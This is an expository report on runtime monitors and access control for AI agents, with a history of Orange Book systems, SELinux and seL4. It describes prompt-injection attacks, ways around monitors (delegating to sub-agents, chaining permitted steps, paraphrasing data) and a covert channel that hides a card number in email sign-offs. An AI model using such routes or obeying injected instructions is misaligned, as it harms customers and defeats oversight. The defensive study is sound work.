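If the refund agent can issue refunds only within 30 days of purchase, the gateway should get the date from a clock that the agent's tools can't influence. The company also needs its own record of tool calls, stored where the agent can't access it.

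Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the documents had suggested, seven needed a more exact description and two got a different verdict. The results apply to one version of each product, running unattended. Li and colleagues notified the vendors, who may already have closed some of these gaps.

### Four designs and what they assume

The file-writing experiment showed a small version of the problem Anderson found in GCOS III, where some parts of the system ran without the check. Researchers have tried to close such gaps at different places between the agent and the things it can change.

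#### A proxy for every tool call

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, or ARM, a proxy between an agent and its tools. Each call has to pass four layers of rules, and any layer can refuse it:

- **Fixed limits:** ARM refuses any text longer than 10,000 characters, anything that looks like a password or access key, and more than 100 calls to one tool in a session.
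- **Origins:** it records where each piece of data came from, and refuses calls that depend on untrusted data.
- **Limits based on the tool's description:** a free-text field such as "comment" may hold only 100 characters, because stolen data could hide there.
- **The company's own rules:** these can ban a tool, limit its use or restrict particular values.

No layer uses a language model, and the whole program is roughly a thousand lines long, so a person can read and test it. Some limits are crude. For example, a support agent that explains each refund in a "note" field would soon reach the 100-character limit.

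ARM also treats a refusal as information. Suppose the agent asks for a celebrity's complaint file and ARM refuses. The agent could then email an outsider to say that a protected file on this person exists, which leaks information even though the file's contents never leave the company. ARM therefore treats the next call after a refusal as influenced by it, and blocks that call.

This could make the agent nearly useless after an honest mistake. In Chinaei's procedure as written, each blocked call counts as a new refusal, so ARM would block the next call too. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM will block some harmless calls but doesn't measure how many. The evaluation used three hand-built attacks, with no real model choosing the actions. ARM blocked all three, a simpler tracker missed all three, and each decision took less than a millisecond.

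#### A boundary around the whole agent

A proxy for tool calls can't inspect the inside of a program that the agent writes and runs. Hempel and colleagues built their monitor, KAIROS, for this case. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only connections to the outside pass through the monitor. Tool calls and the agent's own programs therefore reach the monitor as the same kinds of file or network operations.

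KAIROS releases actions that its policy permits, blocks those that a rule forbids and holds the rest while the agent continues. For example, a coding agent may find a web guide with instructions to install a script that runs during a later step, as many legitimate guides have. KAIROS puts the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent keep working. If the script then tries to send a private key to an unknown recipient, KAIROS blocks it and can discard the script. A person or a second model reviews each held action before it becomes irreversible, but can't release anything that a rule forbids.

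Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 cases in which hidden instructions are meant to misdirect an agent. Attacks succeeded in 47.0 percent of cases without a defence and 2.7 percent with KAIROS. The protected agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks, about the same as the unprotected one. When the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have held, it was no more secure and the agent completed only 42.7 percent of tasks, so the main benefit of holding actions was that the agent completed more tasks.

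The results were weaker under harder conditions. An attacker who kept rewriting the hidden instructions succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks while under attack, compared with a published 55.5 percent for an undefended agent.

These figures measure the monitor's decisions, not the virtual machine. The benchmarks only simulate their tools, so the researchers passed the simulated calls to KAIROS through an adapter. In a separate speed test, the virtual machine added about two milliseconds to each file operation.

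#### An approval step that stops everything

Companies often want a person to approve refunds before an AI agent issues them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether agents wait for that approval. In five of six widely used frameworks for building agents, the approval step paused only its own branch of the work, and other actions the agent had started at the same time went ahead. A support worker could therefore reject a refund that the agent had already promised the customer by email. The sixth framework asked for a person's review only after the action.

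Khan also ran real models in unmodified frameworks, and the pause failed to stop some actions in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. A company might therefore use such a framework for months without trouble, until a model started two actions together or an attacker made it do so.

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve each action before it happens. To stop tools from bypassing it, Khan uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to block all network connections except the one to SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a new tool to SoundGate, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach anything else. With an ordinary wrapper, the tool would have run unchecked without anyone noticing.

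Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared folder, so Khan added separate kernel restrictions for files and shared memory. SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond to each action. Khan also proved properties of a model of SoundGate's core, and the proof work exposed two bugs. A comparison of the model with the running program over 12 million operations found no difference. SoundGate leaves the decision to a person.

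#### An agent without keys

In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), the agent can propose a change but has no password or key to make it, so bypassing the broker would be useless. A separate system approves the proposal and signs a certificate. The broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the target hasn't changed in the meantime. If all three checks pass, the broker obtains a temporary credential, limited as far as the platform allows to that one change, and carries it out.

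In He and Yu's example, an agent gets approval to open a port in a firewall. If somebody decommissions that part of the network before the agent acts, the broker refuses the action. An ordinary permission to edit the firewall would still let the agent open the port.

The broker added 28.2 milliseconds to a typical change on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS. It blocked every unauthorized change in nine kinds of simulated attack and failure, with 1,000 cases of each. But all nine involved requests that reached the broker. He and Yu assume that the cloud platform rejects requests that bypass the broker, and the design depends on this.

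Withdrawing permission took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect. AWS issues these temporary credentials for at least 15 minutes, so a credential can remain valid after the change it was meant for is complete. If the broker fails, no agent can change anything until the broker is working again.

#### Comparing the four

| Design | What the design provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | Verifiability, through a short program with fixed rules; protection from the agent, by running as a separate process | Every tool call goes through the proxy |
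| KAIROS | Complete mediation of the agent's file and network operations | The host computer and the monitor work correctly; for judging where data came from, the agent doesn't disguise it |
| SoundGate | Complete mediation of network traffic; a core whose model Khan proved correct | Somebody has set up the extra restrictions on files and memory; the approvals really come from the person in charge |
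| Sovereign Execution Broker | A match between the approved action and the one that runs; no standing credentials for the agent to misuse | The target systems reject everyone except the broker; the approved actions are safe |

The choice between a gateway and a boundary around the whole agent depends mostly on where the harm would occur. All refunds go through one payment system, so the company can give that system's key to the gateway alone, and the agent can't issue refunds by any other route. A coding agent on a laptop can damage thousands of files that have no credential checks of their own, so a boundary around the whole agent suits it better.

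### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

AWS's refund policy checks the user, the tool and the amount. An agent that made ten refunds of $499 to the same customer would pass the check ten times and pay out $4,990. A monitor that checks each step separately can permit a series of steps that nobody would have approved as a whole. For example, an agent could read a complaint, summarize it and email the summary to a delivery firm, with each step permitted, and the firm would then have the customer's records.

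Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines miss such sequences because they decide each request independently. This limit applies only to monitors without memory. The monitors in Schneider's theorem can use everything that has happened so far, so they can stop any sequence that breaks a rule at a definite step.

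#### Remembering what the agent has done

The simplest remedy is to record some facts about the session and let the rules refer to them. A running total per customer, like the one behind Ray's daily cap on payments, would catch the repeated refunds. Schneider's ban on sending messages after a read would stop the email to the delivery firm.

That ban would also stop the support agent from replying to customers, which is most of its job. Tallam therefore wants monitors to do more than allow or refuse actions. A monitor could also narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of an action, postpone it or ask a person. For instance, after the agent has read a complaint, the monitor might let it write only to the customer concerned and send anything else to the support worker for approval. Tallam's prototype decides in a few millionths of a second, but nobody has yet tested the full design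 on a benchmark with live agents.

Delegation makes an agent's permissions harder to enforce. A main agent without permission to email outsiders might ask a sub-agent to do it. Tallam proposes giving each sub-agent only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents had the same write access as their parents, so delegation neither widened nor reduced that access.

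#### Tracking where the data came from

Information-flow tracking is more precise than a rule about the whole session, because it asks what a particular email contains and who chose its recipient. ARM gives every piece of data one of five trust levels, from the operator's instructions at the top to the tools' own descriptions at the bottom. If an action a depends, directly or through earlier steps, on data d₁ to dₙ, its trust level is

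trust(a) = min(trust(d₁), …, trust(dₙ)).

In one of Chinaei's tests, an agent reads an untrusted email that asks for a $50,000 transfer, uses another tool to summarize it, and sends the summary to the finance department. The simpler tracker recorded only that the text came from the summary tool, which it accepted as a source. ARM traced the text back to the original email and blocked the message.

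KAIROS applies a similar test to the recipient. If the support agent sends a reply to the address in the company's customer database, which the policy lists as trusted, the recipient passes. If the address appears only in the letter, the monitor holds the email for review. It also checks whether the recipient is allowed to see the data in the message. These checks would let the agent do its ordinary work while catching the letter's request for ten other people's complaints.

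Following data through the model is difficult. KAIROS compares the model's input text with its output text, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The comparison can fail if the agent paraphrases or encodes a complaint, and Hempel and colleagues exclude agents that disguise data on purpose. Labelling everything the agent produces after it reads untrusted text would bring back label explosion. ARM's weakness is that it can distinguish a trusted name from an untrusted address in the same record only if a developer has labelled the two fields separately.

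#### Sequences that nobody has described

Memory and tracking help only with sequences that somebody has thought to forbid. For example, a total per customer would miss ten refunds to ten customers who share one bank account. A total per session would miss ten refunds that an agent spreads over ten sessions, so the company should keep its totals in the payment system, where it can count refunds from all sessions and agents.

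Nobody knows how often real agents would find such gaps. Hempel and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of steps that are each legitimate, so a company can learn little about this kind of harm from the 2.7 percent success rate.

A limit on the total damage works even against sequences of actions that nobody has foreseen. If the payment system caps agents' refunds at a total of $2,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that through them each day. Limits work less well for customer records, because even one leaked record may be too many, and the company can't get it back.

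## What mandatory access control achieved in practice

Most of these monitors for agents are research prototypes, so nobody knows how they would fare after ten years in a company with deadlines and a limited budget. Governments and software makers have been trying to build systems with mandatory access control, whose central rules no user can loosen, since the early 1970s. For reasons that are only partly technical, some of these systems never reached a customer, while SELinux, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for Linux, now runs on billions of Android phones.

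### Few buyers for the highest assurance

Parts of the Air Force wanted secure shared computers long before anyone could build one. The Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified missions, with an occasional secret one using the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted staff without any clearance to be able to use the computer that held data on both. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon had a narrower problem. Its programmers had Secret clearances, but the analysts they worked for used Top Secret data. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what became of these requests, from the perspective of someone who worked on several of the projects.

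After Anderson's report, the Air Force began Project Guardian to rebuild the Multics operating system around a small core that would act as the reference monitor. Some senior Air Force executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the project. It had collapsed by 1976. The Data Service Center bought Multics anyway, with Bell and LaPadula's rules added but without the small core. It could accept the weaker product because everyone on the machine already had a Secret clearance. A company can similarly accept a weaker filter on an AI tool if only vetted staff use the tool and they see only masked records.

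In the late 1970s, the Defense Department changed its approach. Instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer makers already sold. The criteria came out in 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. They sorted products into seven classes:

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None; for products that missed the higher classes |
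| C1 and C2 | Discretionary access control; C2 adds a record of each user's actions |
| B1 | Mandatory access control based on labels |
| B2 | A formal model of the policy, a structured design and a search for hidden leaks |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification and verification of the design |

Products needed mandatory control from B1 upward, but they needed the kind of evidence Anderson called for only from B3. AI guardrails have the same gap. A company can lock its central guardrail on Bedrock so that no team can loosen it and still have only test results for the classifier inside.

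Digital Equipment Corporation sought an A1 rating for the VAX security kernel it developed in the 1980s. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the project in retrospect. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, which lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. A customer could run a secret system beside a top secret one and rely on the kernel alone to keep them apart. Digital got the kernel working but cancelled it in 1990, before selling any copies. Too few customers seemed ready to pay for it, and export controls limited sales abroad.

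Lipner writes that the government and vendors invested heavily in Orange Book evaluations, but that the criteria and the security model behind them were eventually "largely abandoned". He offers this as a warning to anyone who wants to mandate better security. The government never made a reference monitor a general requirement afterwards. AC-25, NIST's version of Anderson's requirements, is in none of the seven baselines that CSF Tools lists, which include one for high-impact systems and three for industrial equipment. AI vendors therefore face little outside pressure to meet those requirements.

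Digital had to recover the cost of its kernel from a handful of buyers, whereas AWS can build mandatory, central enforcement once and offer it to every Bedrock customer. Assurance is harder to share across customers in this way. Evaluators in the 1980s could spend years on one fixed version of a product, which was often obsolete by the time they finished. AWS keeps updating Bedrock's filters, so a similar evaluation of them would be out of date almost immediately.

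### Programs allowed to break the rules

Bell and LaPadula's rules provide no ordinary way to declassify a document. If an analyst deletes every secret paragraph from a report, the edited copy is still labeled secret because a program running at the secret level wrote it. Another program has to lower the label, which breaks the rule against writing information to a lower level. Working systems therefore needed trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the rules.

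MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) lists trusted subjects among the things that made formal analysis of security harder than it first appeared. A proof that the monitor enforces its rules doesn't cover programs it exempts, so somebody has to check each of those programs separately. Exemptions became routine enough for official guidance. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992), from the NSA's National Computer Security Center (NCSC), has sections on identifying exemptions and using them responsibly.

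A company that bans customer records from AI models needs a trusted subject if it wants the models' help with complaints. Its masking tool reads the original letter, removes the name, address and card number, and sends the rest to the model. Strictly, this is a write from a secret level to a public one, so the tool needs an exemption. Every complaint that the support team handles with AI relies on that exemption. If the tool misses a card number, the number leaves the company even when the rest of the access control works perfectly.

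So the masking tool should be tested at least as thoroughly as the gateway. A program that lowered labels in 1980 was ordinary code, and it could leave the judgement to a person who read the document and approved its release. But a masking tool built on a classifier makes that judgement automatically, thousands of times a day, and nobody can tell from its code which names it will miss.

Bell, defending his own work, was more positive about the model's legacy than Lipner. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), he argued that the model and the engineering projects around it had identified lasting security principles. The two views are compatible. The ban on writing down still describes well what the company wants from its rule on customer records, even though hardly anyone bought the systems that enforced it.

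### Leaks that the rules do not mention

A monitor can enforce every rule and still miss a leak through something nobody thought of as a way to communicate. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that such a leak would generally leave no sign.

People call such hidden routes covert channels. Suppose a malicious program can read a secret card number and is designed to pass it to a second program running at the public level. The monitor blocks every message between them, but both programs use the same disk.

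1. The programs agree to exchange one bit every tenth of a second.
2. To send a 1, the secret program creates a large file in its own secret folder. To send a 0, it deletes the file.
3. The public program asks how much space is left on the disk, which any program may ask.

A 16-digit card number fits in 54 bits, so the transfer takes less than six seconds. The secret program has written only to a secret folder, and the public program has read only a public fact.

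Engineers can close this channel by giving each program its own share of the disk. Timing channels are much harder to close. The secret program can keep the processor busy to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, and the public program can read the signal by measuring how fast its own work runs. According to a Purdue University lecture, Lipner's answer in 1975 was that each program would need a clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this was possible, since users can also look at a clock on the wall. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. MacKenzie and Pottinger also describe eliminating all covert channels as infeasible in practice.

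An AI agent has a much wider channel than a disk, because it writes text. A support agent that is allowed to reply to customers can end an email with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", and the choice carries one bit. Fifty-four such choices, spread over a few polite and accurate emails, would carry the card number past any filter that looks for digits.

The risk from covert channels depends on who is leaking the data. A covert channel needs a sender that deliberately encodes the data and a receiver that knows the code. The support worker who pastes in a letter isn't encoding anything, and for most companies his letters are a far bigger leak than anything hidden in a greeting. The threat is realistic for an agent that follows instructions hidden in a letter, or for a model that deliberately conceals information. The company can't eliminate these channels by screening text more carefully, but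 it can keep the card number away from the agent.

### Checks that Linux developers missed

Operating systems also show how difficult it is to put a check on every path, even for people who know the code well. Around 2001, Linux developers began adding hooks to the kernel as part of a framework called Linux Security Modules. A hook is a call placed just before a sensitive operation, such as reading a file, that lets a security module like SELinux allow or deny the operation.

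The developers placed the hooks by hand deep inside the kernel, close to the operations they controlled, rather than at the system call interface, where every request from a program enters the kernel. They did this because the kernel may look up a file again after a check at that interface, and a program could swap in a different file in between. But this placement made it harder to confirm that every path had a check, since the checks were not all in one place.

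#### Looking for inconsistencies in a log

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so if an operation usually had a check but sometimes went without one, the omission was likely a mistake. They modified a compiler so that the kernel logged each sensitive operation and the checks that came before it. They ran benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, everyday work and a few test programs of their own, and compared the records.

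They found four anomalies:

| Operation | What went unchecked |
|---|---|
| An old 16-bit version of the call that sets a process's groups | The whole change, though the newer version had a hook |
| Two indirect ways of changing who receives signals about a file | The change of recipient, which had a hook when a program asked for it directly |
| Choosing which signal the kernel sends | The choice of signal |
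| Reading a file that a program has mapped into its memory | Every read after the mapping, even if the program has since lost its permission |

The developers fixed the first three. They dealt with the last by deciding that nobody should map a file into memory if each read of it needs a check. A company can do the same with an AI service, for example by forbidding document uploads that its filter can't screen.

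The method had low overhead, slowing a benchmark by about 10 percent when it recorded one system call in twenty. However, it could only find mistakes on paths that the tests used, and the main benchmark ran only about 20 percent of the kernel's code.

#### Following every path in the source code

The same researchers also analysed the source code without running it. Their tool marked each sensitive object as "unchecked" until it passed a hook, and raised a warning if an unchecked object could reach an operation that needed a checked one. Zhang (2002), in *Type Error Rates*, gives counts for four parts of the kernel that total 524 warnings, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms. The researchers removed about three quarters of them by excluding functions that do harmless work, such as counting how many programs are using a file.

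Among the rest was a real vulnerability, which Zhang's *Category 1* (2002) describes. A program refers to an open file by a number, and the kernel looked that number up twice:

1. The program asks to lock one of its own files, say number 5.
2. The hook looks up number 5, finds the program's own file and approves.
3. Before the kernel applies the lock, another part of the program makes number 5 refer to a different file.
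4. The kernel looks up number 5 again and locks the different file, which no hook has checked.

The login program locks a file that anyone may read, so an attacker could perhaps have used this flaw to interfere with logins. Tests with ordinary programs would probably never have found it, because ordinary programs don't swap files at that moment. Linux without the new hooks was safe from this attack, because its older check came after the second lookup.

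To apply the log method to its model calls, a company can group them by application, region and operation, and look for groups in which most calls have a guardrail result but some don't. The exceptions are probably worth a brief investigation. The company can apply the source code method only to its own applications, because the code that connects Bedrock's models to its guardrails belongs to AWS.

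### SELinux before Android

SELinux gives every process and file a label, and a central policy lists what each kind of process may do to each kind of file. Everything else is forbidden, even to root, the administrator account that can normally do anything on Linux. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this sort of list, but it becomes very long. Smalley and Craig, who worked at the NSA and built the Android version, reported in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013) that the policy for Fedora, a Linux distribution, had 96,010 allow rules.

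A policy for general-purpose Linux has to suit web servers, laptops and laboratory machines, so distributions and users often have to adapt it. When a program fails because a rule is missing, the administrator can learn the policy language and write the rule, or use one command to switch SELinux to permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them. Permissive mode is meant for testing, but an administrator who uses it to fix a broken web server has little reason to switch back once the server works.

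Fedora's policy also had 61 unconfined domains, categories of process that the policy allows to do anything and that are therefore effectively trusted subjects. Google's "inspect only" mode for Model Armor and the LOG_ONLY setting on AWS's agent gateway create the same temptation as permissive mode, which is to leave blocking off. A company that uses them should decide at the outset when it will begin blocking.

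### A short policy from the platform's owner

The problem was simpler on Android because phones ran the same system software, each app already ran as a separate user, and apps mostly shared data through Android's own services. Smalley and Craig wrote a policy from scratch to confine the system's privileged programs, stop apps from bypassing Android's services, and keep apps out of each other's files. These restrictions should not affect legitimate apps.

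| | SE Android | Fedora |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that allow something | 1,251 | 96,010 |
| Unconfined domains | 3 | 61 |
| Size of the compiled policy | 71 KB | 4,828 KB |

App developers and phone owners didn't have to write any rules. The overall score on one benchmark fell by about 0.2 percent, well within the variation between runs.

Google introduced SELinux to Android in stages. According to a talk by Smalley (2014), Android 4.3 shipped with it in permissive mode in July 2013, and Android 4.4 enforced it from the end of October. Enforcement at first covered only a few critical programs, and Android 5.0 extended it to everything a year later. Permissive mode was a brief stage before blocking, and phone owners had no convenient way to switch back to it.

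#### Seven exploits and three careless apps

Smalley and Craig tested their system against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access to Android phones. They had written the policy before studying any of the exploits. None of the seven gave the attacker root's actual powers. Four failed before the attacker got a root account. The other three did get one, but the policy restricted that account like any other.

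The policy could block GingerBreak, an exploit that criminals had already built into malware, at several steps. The exploit attacked the program that manages memory cards, and the policy stopped it as soon as it tried to gather information about that program. Smalley and Craig then allowed this step to see what would happen against a better-prepared attacker, and the policy blocked the connection the exploit needed. When they allowed the connection too, the policy stopped the memory card program from running the attacker's file. They kept allowing steps until the exploit had its root account, but that account still lacked root's powers.

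They also looked at Skype, the security app Lookout and the Opera browser, three legitimate apps that left their files open to every other app on the phone. Skype's files contained the user's home address, contacts and chat logs. Discretionary control let Skype set the permissions on these files, and it set them too loosely. SE Android kept other apps out whatever permissions Skype had set, and it would have protected Lookout's and Opera's files in the same way.

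The builders chose the exploits and ran the tests before the first phone with the system shipped in April 2013, so attackers had had little reason to adapt. The policy initially had no rules for a small program that developers use to test their apps. It confined the exploit against that program but also kept the program from doing its job. The exploit failed completely only after Smalley and Craig wrote rules that gave the program three special powers and required it to drop them before running anything else. This is a good pattern for a company's own exceptions, which tend to be much broader.

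Smalley and Craig acknowledge that SE Android can't stop anything the policy allows, can't stop most attacks on the kernel, and can't control other hardware in the phone, such as the chip that handles the radio connection.

#### Who could do the same for AI

The most useful lesson for AI agents is that the policy limited what the memory card program could do, without needing to recognise an attack. That was enough whether the instructions came from Android or from an attacker. A company can treat its support agent the same way, with access to one customer's file at a time and no way to run new programs. Here too, though, the policy can't prevent misuse of permitted actions. An agent allowed to email customers could still email them something false.

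Google could make SELinux policy mandatory on Android because it owned the platform, and it switched SELinux to enforcing mode within months. For AI models in the cloud, the platform owners are AWS, Microsoft and Google, not the security office of the company using the models. Google, however, starts Model Armor's Gemini integration in a mode that blocks nothing.

Some of this caution is reasonable. Every phone can block other apps from reading Skype's private files because no legitimate app needs to, but a rule against violent text doesn't suit some customers, such as the hospital that summarizes injury reports. The vendors could enforce by default the few rules that nearly everyone wants, such as refusing calls when the named guardrail doesn't exist, and let customers set the thresholds.

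For rules that do vary, Smalley and Craig added a check at installation that could refuse an app because of the permissions it requested, even if the phone's owner had agreed to them. Writing rules for each of hundreds of apps was impractical, so the check grouped apps by the certificate their developers had signed them with and applied a default to the rest. A company with two hundred AI applications could likewise sort them into four or five groups, with a strict default for any unclassified application.

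### A kernel with a proof

SELinux is part of the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat it. seL4 is much smaller because it is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the protected core and runs everything else, such as file systems and device drivers, as ordinary programs. Heiser and Elphinstone, who worked on seL4, describe it as the first operating system kernel to have its implementation completely formally verified.

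The proof, finished in 2009, shows that the C code never does anything its specification forbids. The kernel had roughly 9,000 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into reusable tools and methods. The proof holds only if the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language are correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine code directly. They also proved that a properly configured seL4 keeps one program's data from reaching another, though that proof does not cover timing leaks.

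So the third of Anderson's requirements is achievable for a real product, which was still in doubt when Digital cancelled its kernel. The part of an AI guardrail that could benefit is the part that acts on the filter's verdict. A small program can receive a request, look up the caller, wait for the verdict and block the call if the filter rejects it. A proof could establish that no request reaches the model without a verdict from the filter.

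Proving that a gateway works correctly would not establish that the filter behind it makes the right decisions. If the filter missed 12 percent of customer records, the gateway would still let those records through.

### The case against learning from military computers

Critics have argued that this history is mostly about the armed forces and therefore predicts little about business. According to a version of this argument carried by the Information Security News mailing list in 2001, the Orange Book was designed for government installations, which faced very different threats from companies. In this view, formal models like Bell-LaPadula, on which the Orange Book rested, don't scale well in offices because they ignore most everyday security problems. The Orange Book was also said to be written for standalone machines and "doomed by the advent of client-server computing". Schaefer confirms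 in his retrospective, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly directed at standalone computers.

The critics are right to fault the Orange Book as a purchasing standard. A company would learn very little by sorting today's guardrails into classes from D to A1, because the classes assume labels that prompts don't have and versions that stay fixed. Much of a usage policy also has little to do with military secrecy. For example, checking whether a person actually reviewed a hiring decision doesn't involve controlling how information moves between classification levels.

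Android is the main counterexample. SELinux came from the NSA and includes a mechanism for handling secret and top secret data, but Smalley and Craig used it to isolate apps from one another without ranking them. Mandatory access control succeeded on Android in a networked consumer product whose users were unfamiliar with security clearances. Besides their secrecy rules, the military systems shared a small market and a need for expensive evidence that they were secure, while Android's version required no money or effort from its users.

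The rule on customer records is also closer to a military rule than the critics suggest. The military had an easier task in one respect, because it had already labelled its documents and could punish people who ignored the rules. Even so, the Data Service Center settled for Multics without the security kernel. A company whose documents are mostly unlabelled and whose staff can open a chatbot on their phones should expect at least as much pressure to accept weaker security.
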